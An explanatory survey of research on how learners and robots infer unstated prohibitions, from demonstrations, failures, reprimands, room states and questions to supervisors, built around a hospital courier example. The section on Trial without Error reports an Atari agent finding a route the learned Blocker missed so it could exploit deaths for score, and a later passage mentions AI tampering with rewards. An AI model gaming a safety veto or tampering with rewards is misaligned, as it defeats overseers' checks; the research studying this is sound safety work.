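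*Show or Tell?* used a cooperative teaching game in which teacher and learner did not always perceive the same things. This mismatch impaired teaching through language more than teaching by demonstration, but demonstrations were less likely to convey nuanced information. For example, a trainee who can't tell green from red can't use the instruction "Stay out of the room with the green door", but can learn by watching someone stop at the door. It is much harder to convey "except during an alarm" this way.

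### Assuming that everyone follows the same rules

People also learn from a whole community at once. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) models newcomers who assume that most people comply with one shared set of norms while pursuing their own desires. A newcomer starts with a range of possible prohibitions and obligations and updates the probability of each by approximate Bayesian inference from the compliance and violations it observes. The paper demonstrates the method with simulated agents in a *Markov game*, which extends a Markov decision process to several agents.

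A learner who assumes that norms are shared can treat each person's conduct as evidence about everyone's rules. Suppose a newcomer thinks there is a 10% chance that a room is off limits. Ten people each pass it once without going in, though each would have had a 30% chance of entering if it were allowed. If the newcomer assumes they all follow the same rules, the evidence favours a ban by a factor of $1/0.7^{10}$, or about 35, and the probability of a ban rises to 80%. If each person might have a private rule, the newcomer has only one observation relevant to each rule, and the probability that any particular person has a rule against entering rises only to 14%.

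A community also contains people with different aims, so a rule that never inconveniences a courier may inconvenience a nurse. Kim and colleagues pooled many tasks to gain this advantage, although a newcomer must also judge which rules apply only to nurses. If nobody in the community has a reason to enter the archive, the newcomer's initial estimate of the archive rule's probability does not change.

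Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that groups can converge on shared norms even when their members start with different beliefs about them, and that wide adherence then helps newcomers learn the norms quickly. But the shared norms need not include all the original rules. Suppose each generation of couriers learned only by watching the previous one, and assumed rooms were open unless it saw evidence otherwise. The archive rule would disappear from everyone's beliefs within one generation, though deliveries would look the same as before.

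### What watching can explain

None of these experiments showed people only lawful conduct, in tasks where breaking the rule would have brought no benefit, and then checked whether they found the real rule. The studies of single actions come closest, and the children in them found rules that did not exist. Probably few of people's correct beliefs about untested prohibitions come from watching alone. Watching works better for learning a rule that people give something up to obey, like the one about the ward, and for learning what is permitted, as when a trainee sees colleagues eating in the canteen.

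People probably learn most of what they know about rules as specific as the one about the stairwell door by being told or corrected. Deliberate demonstrations can supply some of the same information if the teacher remembers the rule and can find a way to show it.

A trainee who hesitates at the archive door is more likely to be relying on prior expectations, which come partly from rules learned elsewhere and partly from reasoning. May argues that Nichols's statistical account leaves out much of this reasoning. For example, many Americans came to accept gay people in general after someone they loved came out, because they could no longer justify respecting that person's relationship while disapproving of similar ones. Similarly, a trainee who would not want a stranger near their own medical records might conclude that they should stay out of a room full of other people's. They would hesitate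 just as much in a hospital that lets couriers use its archive.

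## Experiments that add violations, sanctions or the state of the world

To find out whether a particular hospital bars couriers from its archive, a trainee needs evidence that would differ between a hospital with the rule and one without it. A supervisor might mark a recorded walk as a violation, or reprimand someone in the corridor. The building may also hold traces of what people have done or avoided. The trainee can observe all of this without asking anyone.

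### One marked walk

Suppose a supervisor reviews the couriers' recordings, catching 90% of violations and wrongly marking 1% of lawful walks as violations. One recording shows a courier entering the archive, and the supervisor marks it as a violation. That mark is 90 times as likely if the archive is closed as if it is open, so it is strong evidence for the rule. If unrestricted couriers would enter the archive on one walk in a thousand, it would take about 4,500 walks that stay out of the archive to provide equally strong evidence. No number of such walks would be enough if unrestricted couriers would never enter the archive anyway.

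The mark does not show which acts the rule forbids. Suppose that on this walk the courier entered the archive, took down a file, read it, put the blood sample on a desk and came back late, none of which appears in any earlier recording. Even if the mark is certainly right, the learner can infer only that at least one of the five acts is forbidden, much as Chou and colleagues' learner could infer only that a shorter route must contain a forbidden step.

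The learner can now use unmarked walks to narrow down what caused the mark. If couriers on later unmarked walks put samples on desks and come back late, those two actions are ruled out and three possible explanations remain. A second marked walk, on which the courier only steps inside the archive and leaves, would suggest that entering is prohibited. The learner still wouldn't know whether the rule covers only this archive or every room that holds patients' records.

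Constraint learners that generate their own violations have no labels showing which states are forbidden, so *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) treats the generated runs as an unlabelled mixture of permitted and forbidden states.

### Learning from failed attempts

Shiarlis and colleagues (2016), in *Inverse reinforcement learning from failure*, extended the maximum-entropy approach to learn from both good and failed demonstrations. The standard method looks for a policy that matches the good demonstrations on a list of *features*, which are measurable quantities such as the number of visits to a room. Their version also adds a term to the quantity it maximizes:

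$$\sum_k w_k z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is the gap between the learned policy and the failed demonstrations on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is a weight that the algorithm learns. As *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) explains, this term favours large gaps. The algorithm concentrates first on fitting the good demonstrations and later on moving away from the failures.

Suppose good walks average zero archive visits and zero canteen visits, while failed walks average one archive visit and zero canteen visits. A policy that matches the good walks differs from the failures only on the archive, so the extra term counts only against the archive. The failures distinguish the archive from the canteen, which the good walks cannot do. But the policy must still match the good walks, so it avoids both places.

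Shiarlis and colleagues found that their method learned faster and generalized better than the standard one on simulated and real-robot data, especially with few good demonstrations. Their method needs someone to label the failures, and it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, as *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) points out. If none of those features distinguishes the archive from other rooms, the method can't learn the rule from any number of failures.

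Recent work focuses on finding the step that went wrong in a failed run. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) argues that treating every step of a failed run as bad throws away the correct parts. In *CARF*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a program to estimate how much each short stretch of movement advances a robot's task. The robot then imitates the stretches of a failed run that make progress, learns to avoid those that set the task back, and ignores the unclear ones.

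Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, separated the two kinds of data in another way. Their robot used recorded collisions to estimate how good or bad each situation was, but copied actions only from successful runs. Both teams also tried mixing the failures in with everything else:

| Test | Good runs only | Failures mixed in | Failures handled separately |
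|---|---|---|---|
| Hanging a mug, success rate (Zhao and colleagues) | 50% | 35% | 85% |
| Lifting a block, success rate (Zhao and colleagues) | 38% | 32% | 48% |
| Crossing cluttered rooms, collision rate (Wang and colleagues) | 12.3% | 14.8% | 10.9% |

Mixing in the failures made every result worse, because the robots partly learned to repeat them. The gains from keeping the failures separate are less certain, because the mug result is based on 20 trials per method and the improvement in collisions is smaller than the variation between Wang and colleagues' runs.

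Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*, build the contrast into a single objective. Let $d^\pi$, $d^G$ and $d^B$ describe how often the learned policy, the good runs and the bad runs take each action in each state. The learner minimizes

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi \,\|\, d^G) - \alpha\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(d^\pi \,\|\, d^B),$$

so it moves towards the good runs and away from the bad ones. They prove that the objective is convex if $\alpha$ is at most 1, which means that an optimizer can't get stuck at a second-best solution. For most tasks, they gave the learner one good run, ten bad runs and a large unlabelled mixture. Across 18 datasets it averaged 94.1, on a scale where random behaviour scores 0 and expert behaviour about 100. Without the runs labelled bad, it averaged 78.8. In tests with fewer bad runs, even one was enough for good performance.

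These results are good evidence that a few labelled failures can improve a robot's performance, but weaker evidence about prohibitions, because failing at a task is different from breaking a rule. Hoang and colleagues' bad runs came from unskilled policies, not from skilled ones that broke rules. A courier who cuts through the isolation ward delivers the sample early, so a program that scores progress would probably select that stretch for imitation. The collisions in Wang and colleagues' recordings are closer to violations, but the reward function already penalized collisions, so the recordings helped the robot predict where collisions would happen rather than learn that it should avoid them.

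*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran) comes closer to the supervisor's marks. Its learner receives whole runs that reflect risky or undesirable behaviour, because the cost of each step is often hard to specify. In *No Experts, No Problem* (Hoang, Mai and Varakantham, 2025), the learner has bad demonstrations but no expert ones. Such a learner could discover that the archive is closed, but no demonstration would show it that the canteen is open.

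All these methods need a recording of someone breaking the rule. Shiarlis and colleagues note that producing failures on purpose is sometimes easier than producing successes. A hospital could therefore record a staged walk into the archive and label it as a violation, but only someone who already knew the rule would think to do so.

### What a reprimand adds

People often react when someone breaks a rule, even if no supervisor has labelled the recording. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) presents a learner that infers rules from these reactions and from the routes agents choose on a map. It compares each possible rule, such as "never enter this place", with the hypothesis that there are no rules. The learner is given each agent's goal and every route to it, but not which rule a reprimand was for.

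In the experiments, onlookers noticed 99% of violations and reprimanded 99% of those they noticed. Each step also had a 1% chance of drawing an undeserved reprimand. If someone enters the archive and is reprimanded, the reprimand alone favours a rule against entering the archive by a factor of about 98. If nobody reacts, the silence counts against the rule by a factor of about 50. A walk that stays out of the archive has the same chance of a reprimand with or without the rule, so reactions to it are not evidence for or against the rule.

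The learner must also consider how surprising it would be for someone to break the rule. Suppose there are four equally likely routes to a goal and one passes through the archive. Combining the route with the reaction, Cranefield and colleagues' formulas give these factors in favour of the rule:

| What the learner sees | If 1% of people ignore rules | If 30% of people ignore rules |
|---|---|---|
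| A route that avoids the archive, no reprimand | 1.33 | 1.23 |
| A route through the archive, with a reprimand | 0.98 | 29 |
| A route through the archive, no reprimand | 0.0002 | 0.006 |

A reprimand in the archive is strong evidence of a rule when 30% of people ignore rules, but it hardly changes the odds when only 1% do. Violations are then about as rare as undeserved reprimands, so either could explain the reprimand almost equally well. Reprimands are therefore most useful in societies where people often misbehave. This fits the experiments, in which reprimands had a larger effect when 30% of behaviour was non-compliant.

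Cranefield and colleagues tested the learner on a random map of 35 places. They measured *precision*, the share of the learner's own routes that obeyed the true rules, and *recall*, the share of lawful routes that it was willing to use. After 20 observations, the averages over 50 repetitions were:

| Chance that an agent ignores the rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 65% | 96% |
| 30% | 67% | 85% |
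| 60% | 62% | 81% |
| 100% | 57% | 74% |

Even in the best case, about a third of the learner's routes broke a rule, but it still did much better than two older methods. One assumed that agents mostly comply, and the other relied on reprimands. Both inferred so many false rules that they rejected nearly every lawful route. The comparison may favour the new learner, because Cranefield and colleagues wrote the test rules in the language that learner used.

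They report that reprimands raised precision and lowered recall when 30% of behaviour was non-compliant, but they say in their conclusion that reprimands substantially improved recall.

The learner also needed a list of every rule it might find. Cranefield and Dhiman (2021), in *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling*, replaced the list with a grammar that generates possible rules, and searched among them in a simulated robot task. This lets the learner consider rules that nobody listed in advance, but the grammar adds no evidence about a rule that never affected anyone's behaviour.

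If everyone obeys a rule, nobody is reprimanded for breaking it. The learner still has the detour as evidence of the ward rule, but if couriers always take the best permitted route, it has neither a detour nor a reprimand as evidence of the archive rule.

### Beliefs that nobody tests

The demonstrators may be in a similar position, because they too learn about rules partly from how others react. In 1993, the economists Drew Fudenberg and David Levine introduced the *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which everyone does what is best according to their beliefs and observes nothing that contradicts those beliefs. Their beliefs about acts that nobody tries can still be wrong. A Nash equilibrium is stricter, because each person's choice must be best given what the others would actually do.

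Suppose the hospital abolished the archive rule years ago, but the couriers never heard. They think anyone who enters has a 10% chance of losing their job, and they consider losing it as bad as wasting 10,000 minutes. Entering to fetch a file would save 20 minutes, but the expected loss, as they see it, is equivalent to 1,000 minutes. They all walk to the far copy instead, so none of them finds out that the archive is open. This can continue as long as nobody experiments or wanders in by mistake.

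A learner that sees these couriers turn down a 20-minute saving infers that the archive is closed. This matches what the couriers believe but not the hospital's rules. So even when demonstrators pass up a tempting violation, their choice is reliable evidence of the rules only if they know the current ones.

Demonstrators can also wrongly believe that something is allowed. If the archive is closed but the couriers think it is open, neither they nor a learner watching them will discover the mistake until a courier has a reason to go in.

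### An unbroken vase in a busy room

A room's condition can reflect everything that has happened there, including what no one recorded. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a fragile vase stands unbroken in the middle of a busy room, people have probably been taking care not to break it.

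Suppose 200 people a day pass a vase in a hospital corridor. People who didn't care about it would knock it over on 1% of passes, and careful people on 0.01%. An intact vase after one day favours "people care" by a factor of about 7. If it is still intact after a week, the factor is about 1.1 million. In a corridor that nobody uses, an intact vase provides no evidence about whether people care.

Shah and colleagues' algorithm performs a more general version of this calculation. It assumes that a person, Alice, acted for some time before the robot arrived and left the world in state $s_0$. Her reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the number of broken vases, and $\theta$ is the list of weights. The algorithm considers every history that could have ended in $s_0$:

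$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} P(\text{history} \mid \theta).$$

The robot then uses a maximum-entropy model of Alice's choices to look for reward weights that make the observed state likely. It adds the inferred reward to the reward for its own task.

They tested this in small simulated rooms where the robot's instructions left out something that mattered. They compared it with a robot that penalized any change to the features it first observed, and with one that penalized making other states harder to reach:

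| Test | Penalize change | Penalize lost options | Infer from the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid a vase on the direct route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase and a moving toy train | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Collect apples without instructions | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Use up a battery to keep the train running, without instructions | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Avoid a vase far from Alice's route | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

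The last row directly tests a prohibition that the demonstrator never came near violating. Alice's route went nowhere near the vase, so the vase would have survived whether or not she cared about it. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase on the way to its goal. The two penalties protected the vase because they discourage change by default, but this also discouraged the robot from using the battery.

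Shah and colleagues then tried the same room without telling the algorithm where Alice had started. It considered every starting point, including some from which her shortest route would have gone through the vase. If she had started at one of those points, the intact vase was evidence that she cared about it, and this time the robot avoided it.

This result is safer, but the algorithm had no new evidence about Alice. If she had started in the same corner and not cared about the vase, the room would have looked the same and the robot would still have avoided the vase. The robot avoided it because the algorithm was uncertain where she had started, and that uncertainty worked much like a cautious default rule.

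The algorithm also has to assume how long Alice had been acting. When the assumed time was too long, it still tended to infer correctly what the robot should avoid, because a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care. It did worse at inferring tasks, because collecting only two apples in 100 steps would mean that Alice didn't want apples very much.

Shah and colleagues describe their assumptions as unrealistic. They gave the robot an exact model of how its world worked and chose features for it, such as "number of broken vases". Without such a model, a robot can't easily infer what people caused. If a cleaner replaces broken vases every night, an intact vase in the morning shows only that nobody has broken it since the last replacement. The inferred reward also imposes a penalty rather than a ban, so a large enough reward for the robot's task could outweigh it.

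For prohibitions like the archive rule, the method has the advantage of drawing on far more people than a month of recordings does. If people with no rule to follow would disturb something on one pass in a thousand, a factor of 20 requires 2,995 clean passes, which 200 people a day supply in 15 days. These people also include nurses, cleaners and visitors, some of whom may have had reasons to do what no courier ever wanted to do.

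However, the state of the world is evidence only of actions that leave a trace. Someone who looks into the archive and leaves may change nothing, so the archive could be tidy even if many people enter it carefully. A paper seal on the stairwell door would show whether anyone had opened it, but an intact seal would be evidence for the alarm rule only if the alarm had rung while people were nearby and had a reason to use the stairs.

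Deliberate precautions can reveal more. Suppose the archive has a keypad on its door, and that hospitals put keypads on 80% of the rooms they close to couriers and 4% of the rooms they leave open. The keypad makes the odds of a rule against entering 20 times higher, even if nobody has ever wanted to go in, because the evidence comes from the people who made the rule. But the keypad may be there to keep visitors out, and couriers may have the code.

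Shah and colleagues suggest that a robot could use what it infers to tell Alice where her instructions conflict with her apparent preferences and ask her for more information.

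## Experiments that ask people about acts nobody has performed

The simplest question a learner could ask a hospital supervisor is whether couriers may enter the records archive. This is a counterfactual query because no courier has gone in, but the supervisor can still answer it.

An efficient courier takes the same route with or without the archive rule, but the supervisor answers "no" if the rule exists and "yes" if it doesn't, whether or not breaking it would have saved time. The stairwell rule is just as easy to ask about, because the supervisor can say whether couriers may open the door during a fire alarm without anyone setting one off.

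### What an answer is worth

Suppose people answer such questions wrongly 5% of the time, whatever the true rule is. One answer of "forbidden" then gives

$$\frac{P(\text{"forbidden"} \mid \text{prohibition})}{P(\text{"forbidden"} \mid \text{no prohibition})} = \frac{0.95}{0.05} = 19.$$

A second independent answer multiplies this by 19 again, for a factor of 361. If unrestricted couriers would look into the archive on one walk in a thousand, the first answer alone is worth nearly 3,000 clean walks. How far the answers should convince the learner depends on what it believed beforehand:

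| Probability of a ban before asking | After one "forbidden" | After two |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.7% |
| 10% | 68% | 98% |
| 1% | 16% | 78% |

An answer of "permitted" is equally strong evidence against a prohibition, so the learner can find out that the canteen is open even if no courier ever eats there during a delivery.

The factor of 361 holds only if the two people's mistakes are independent. Suppose instead that there is a 4% chance that all the staff believe the wrong thing, perhaps because of an outdated notice, and that each person otherwise misspeaks 1% of the time. One answer still gives a factor of about 19, but two give only about 24. Asking more couriers would then hardly help, and it would be better to ask whoever makes the rules.

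### Questions about simulated behaviour

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, built a learner that makes up its own questions. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a simulator of the environment. It then invents short pieces of behaviour, asks a user to label each step good, neutral or unsafe, and trains several neural networks to predict the labels. It looks for four kinds of behaviour to ask about:

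- behaviour on which the networks disagree most
- behaviour they rate highest, to catch bad acts that they wrongly favour
- behaviour they rate lowest, to collect examples of unsafe acts
- behaviour unlike anything the user has already labelled

One experiment by Reddy and colleagues comes close to the test that the constraint-learning studies lacked. An agent had to reach a goal in a square that also contained a trap. During training it started in the lower left, and the trap was out of the way in the upper right. They note that a model trained only on the demonstrations would not have learned about the trap. They then moved the starting point to the upper right, so the agent had to get around the trap to reach the goal.

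ReQueST learned to classify every unsafe state as unsafe without visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap. Two other learners could ask only about things they had done in training. They identified none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

This is good evidence that asking questions can reveal a prohibition the demonstrations never tested, but the conditions were very favourable. The user was a program that knew the true labels, and a question could place the agent anywhere in the square. A simpler learner that asked about random positions also learned the task, though it needed more questions. So being able to ask about unvisited places probably mattered more than choosing the questions cleverly, at least in a space small enough to cover at random.

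Reddy and colleagues also varied how realistic the questions had to be. In a car-racing game, realistic questions worked best, partly because people would find strange images hard to judge. In the square, the learner needed unrealistic questions that moved the agent straight to distant points. The same choice arises for a courier's learner, because the most realistic questions are about walks like those it has already seen, and these will not include the archive.

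Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the idea with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. The agent had to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena, which provided data for the learner's simulator. Contractors then spent ten hours watching simulated clips and drawing a curve for each one to rate the behaviour from moment to moment.

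A standard learner fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid falling. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events, all of them mistakes that contractors made while exploring. The ReQueST agent was less capable, collecting on average two of the three apples, while the standard learner collected all three. When the researchers removed every recording that contained a fall and repeated the whole process, the agent was about as safe as before. So a person's judgement of simulated clips can replace recorded violations.

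Contractors had instructions to give negative scores near the edge. The experiment therefore shows that people can pass on a rule through their labels, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. Contractors also had instructions to explore thoroughly instead of just collecting apples. A simulator trained on a month of ordinary deliveries would have no data showing the inside of the archive, so it could not produce a clip of a courier reading a file there.

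### Blocking an act before it happens

An older approach is to let the learner try actions while a person watches and blocks any that are unacceptable. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tested this on three Atari games. For about four and a half hours, one of the researchers watched every frame and replaced catastrophic actions with safe ones. The team then trained a second program, the Blocker, to imitate these decisions and take over from the person.

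In Pong, moving the paddle near the bottom of the screen counted as a catastrophe, although it does no harm in the ordinary game. In Space Invaders, the catastrophe was shooting one's own barriers. The Blocker prevented every catastrophe in both games. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the Blocker cut deaths from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

In Road Runner, the agent could score more by dying at the right moment, because it then got to repeat an easy level. An early Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, however, the agent discovered that it could run along the top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the coyote, and the Blocker did not detect the danger. Spending 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retraining the Blocker reduced deaths by a factor of 20. A learned veto is thus tested most where breaking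 the rule raises the score, because the agent keeps searching for cases that the veto misses.

Saunders and colleagues also worked out the cost in human time:

$$\text{time} = \text{seconds per observation} \times \frac{\text{observations}}{\text{catastrophes attempted}} \times \text{catastrophes needed}.$$

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 seconds, or just over four hours. The middle number, the observations per attempted catastrophe, was small because an untrained agent attempts catastrophes often. An agent that had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone would attempt one only about once in 100,000 observations, and the same training set would then take 110 days to collect. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges, the estimate was at least a year.

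Blocking therefore takes a lot of human supervision for the same prohibitions that demonstrations leave untested. A competent courier robot with samples to deliver might not approach the archive door for years, and until it does, the person watching has nothing to correct, like the demonstrator in DAgger.

Later systems have tried to reduce how much people have to watch. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes one earlier method that asks for help when a situation looks novel or risky, and another that treats the start of any human intervention as a penalty. Its own system trains a second agent to decide when to intervene in a robot's learning, what to do instead and when to hand back control, with a person as the last resort. This saves labour, but the second agent still has to be given the archive rule or learn it.

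### Asking for a particular errand

People can also respond with a demonstration instead of an answer. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* describes an algorithm that chooses where the demonstrator should start and finish. It uses the demonstrations so far to generate several guesses about the shape of a forbidden region. For each guess, it finds the least certain point on the region's edge, then picks a start and a goal outside the region so that an efficient route between them would touch that point. If the demonstrator goes around that point, the edge is probably there.

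The algorithm chooses starts and goals that would make it tempting to violate a suspected prohibition, so it can test the prohibition without anyone having to break a rule. In simulations of a wheeled vehicle, it correctly classified 99.96%, 100% and 99.56% of test points for three obstacle shapes, compared with 97.88%, 99.12% and 94.92% for a version that chose starts and goals at random. Most of this improvement was near the obstacles' edges. For a simulated quadcopter, accuracy was 99.19% with the algorithm and 94.23% with random choices. The algorithm also did better than random choices with a real robot arm, though the paper gives no accuracy figure for that test.

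People respond to requested errands by acting, so they don't need to be able to describe their rules. But this method would not reveal the archive rule. An algorithm that varies only the start and the goal, and keeps both outside the suspected region, cannot give people a reason to enter a room with one door. Amin and Singh's learner had the same limitation when it could only add walls.

### Rules that people can read and correct

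The methods so far train a network or fill in a map, and a supervisor can't easily check either. *Symplex* (Deane and Ray, 2025) presents a system that writes its constraints as logical rules in terms people use. In a traffic simulator, it learned from expert drivers that a car must stay on the road and must not enter a junction on red.

To propose a rule, Symplex takes an action that its driving policy prefers but no expert has taken, then looks for a general rule that covers the action. A person can reject the proposed rule, suggest a concept to include in it, or supply an unlabelled example that might reveal an exception. When Deane and Ray added a pothole that blocked the road, the system learned that a car may leave the road to get round it. It could learn this because it treats rules as penalties, with larger penalties for newer rules.

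The paper is a three-page abstract that describes how a person could speed up learning but doesn't measure the benefit. Symplex also begins with the same tempting violations as other constraint learners, so it would not propose an archive rule from ordinary deliveries. Its potential advantage is that a supervisor can read and edit the rules it learns, which isn't possible with only a map of costs. If it learns that couriers may not enter the isolation ward, for example, a supervisor can widen the rule to "rooms with confidential records or infectious patients". But a supervisor would probably notice a mistake in a listed rule more easily than a missing rule.

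### Choosing what to ask

A learner can ask only about acts it can represent, and there may be far too many to ask about each one. If it describes each situation with 20 yes-or-no features, such as whether the alarm is ringing, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, combinations. At ten seconds per answer, asking about all of them would take 121 days without a break.

The learner needs far fewer questions if it assumes that each rule involves at most two features. It can then ask about every pair of values with 760 questions, which takes about two hours. These questions would cover the stairwell rule, which involves the door and the alarm. They would miss a rule against couriers using the left-hand lift on Thursdays if the lift, the day and the person's job are three separate features. If none of the 20 features records the day of the week, the learner can't ask about Thursdays.

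Another way to ask fewer questions is to ask only when the answer could change the plan. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) consider a robot that has to switch something off in another room. On the way it could dirty a carpet, move boxes or open doors, and it doesn't know which of these its user would mind. It assumes it may not change any feature it is unsure about until the user says it may.

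Their algorithm finds the best plan with nothing locked, then locks the features that this plan would change and finds the best plan again. It repeats this until no new features appear. In the example, the relevant features are the carpet, two boxes and one door. No best plan would touch the third box, whatever the user allowed, so the robot never asks about it. There are 16 ways to lock the four relevant features, and the algorithm can skip 11 of them because the best plan for each is already known.

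By this test, a robot with a blood sample has no reason to ask about the archive. Not knowing the rule is harmless because the robot treats the archive as locked. It has a reason to ask once somebody sends it for a file. This solves much of the problem of untested prohibitions, provided that the archive is among the robot's features, someone is there to answer, and the robot knows accurately what each plan would change.

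The order of the questions also affects how many are needed. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) gives an example with two possible routes. Both require the same act, which has a 50% chance of being allowed, and each also requires an act of its own, which has a 60% chance. Asking first about the acts most likely to be allowed takes 2.24 questions on average to find a safe route or show that there is none. Asking first about the shared act takes 1.7, because a "no" rules out both routes. Finding the exact best order becomes impractical as the number of relevant features grows, but the paper's approximate method came close to the best order with much less computation.

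### When the answer is misleading

The 5% rate of wrong answers was only an illustration, and these experiments give little idea of the true rate. Reddy and colleagues used simulated users, Saunders and colleagues themselves supervised the agents and enforced rules they had made up, and the contractors in the 3D arena had instructions about what to penalize.

People may also say one thing and do another. Those contractors were supposed to avoid the edge but sometimes fell off, so their labels were a better guide to the rule than their behaviour. In other cases, behaviour could easily be the better guide. A supervisor might say that couriers never enter the archive, even though everyone accepts that they may when a surgeon urgently needs a file. A learner that relied on the supervisor's answer would learn the official rule but miss the accepted exception, which it could learn by watching an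 emergency.

The wording of a question can cause errors that are harder to detect. If a learner asks whether it may "go through the second door on the left", the supervisor may say yes without realizing that the door leads to patients' records. Suppose such descriptions lead people to approve a forbidden act 30% of the time, while they still reject a permitted one only 5% of the time. An answer of "permitted" then raises the odds that the act is permitted by a factor of only 3.2, down from 19. Repeating the question in the same words won't help much, because the next person will lack the same information.

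Pictures can also leave things out. Rahtz and colleagues give the example of a robot holding a porcelain cup high above a stone floor. The cup can go from safely held to broken with almost no visible warning, so a person has few near-misses to mark as dangerous. They also warn that future AI systems may tamper with their own rewards in ways that people cannot recognize. Reddy and colleagues are similarly concerned that, in tasks such as running a public transport system, a user may be unable to tell from a description whether a course of action is good.

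### Noticing that the instructions do not cover a case

A learner has to notice that it doesn't know something before it can ask a good question about it. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to detect such gaps when engineers have written the reward by hand. In the paper's example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly, preferring dirt paths to grass. She doesn't think of lava, so her reward function doesn't give it a sensible value, and a robot that follows the function exactly may drive into it.

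Their robot treats the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, and only in the places she had in mind when she wrote it. Let $\tilde w$ be the reward she wrote and $w^*$ the one she really wants. They assume

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta \times \text{expected true reward, in training, of the behaviour } \tilde w \text{ produces}\big),$$

where $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing rewards. The training maps contain no lava, so a reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it lead to the same behaviour there. The evidence cannot favour either. This is the two-rulebooks argument again, but the robot uses it to work out what it doesn't know.

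It then plans for the worst case. It samples many rewards that fit the evidence, scores each step by the lowest value any of them assigns, and chooses the route that scores best. Planning for the average would not be enough, because the average reward for lava could be zero even if some samples gave it a very low reward.

On test maps that were 5% lava, this robot entered lava much less often than one that followed the written reward. It did this without a lava detector, using 50 raw measurements of each square. It performed considerably worse when a classifier first sorted the squares into dirt, grass and target. The robot can be cautious only about differences that appear in its inputs, and the classifier could remove those differences by labeling lava as a target.

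Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid "a giant pot of gold" as well as lava. They expect follow-up questions to be the key to improving on this, and *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) adds such questions to their method. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) combines questions with cautious planning, which it describes as preferring actions whose reward varies little across the plausible reward functions.

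A rough calculation shows what a question can save. Suppose a robot needs a file, and there is a 10% chance that the archive is closed to it. Walking to the far copy takes 20 extra minutes, breaking the rule is as bad as losing 1,000 minutes, and asking takes one minute. The table gives the expected loss compared with a robot that already knows the rule:

| What the robot does | Expected loss, in minutes |
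|---|---|
| Goes in | 98 |
| Walks to the far copy | 18 |
| Asks, and gets a wrong answer 5% of the time | 6.8 |

Asking would be the best choice even if it took ten minutes. A robot that asks can also reuse the answer on later errands, whereas the cautious robot loses the 20 minutes every time.

### Whether the questions can ever stop

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that can ask a mentor what to do in its current situation. A supervisor will not want to answer questions forever, but a low average error rate is not good enough when some mistakes are irreparable. If a robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster on each errand, it has only a 37% chance of completing 1,000 errands without a disaster.

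In general, a learner whose questions to a mentor become rare is provably almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor could always have avoided it. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn by ordinary methods, both the rate of questions and the learner's extra risk of catastrophe, compared with the mentor's, can fall towards zero.

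The learner doesn't have to work out the rules for this, but it does have to ask again when it is first sent to fetch a file. A mentor who sees it carrying a blood sample will tell it to keep to the corridor, which reveals nothing about the archive. Both of their results assume that what the mentor does in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, so they depend on how the learner measures similarity. An errand to fetch a file may start in the same place as an ordinary delivery, use the same corridors at the same time of day, and differ only in the last door. If the learner's measure gives that door little weight, the assumption fails, and the learner may go in without asking.
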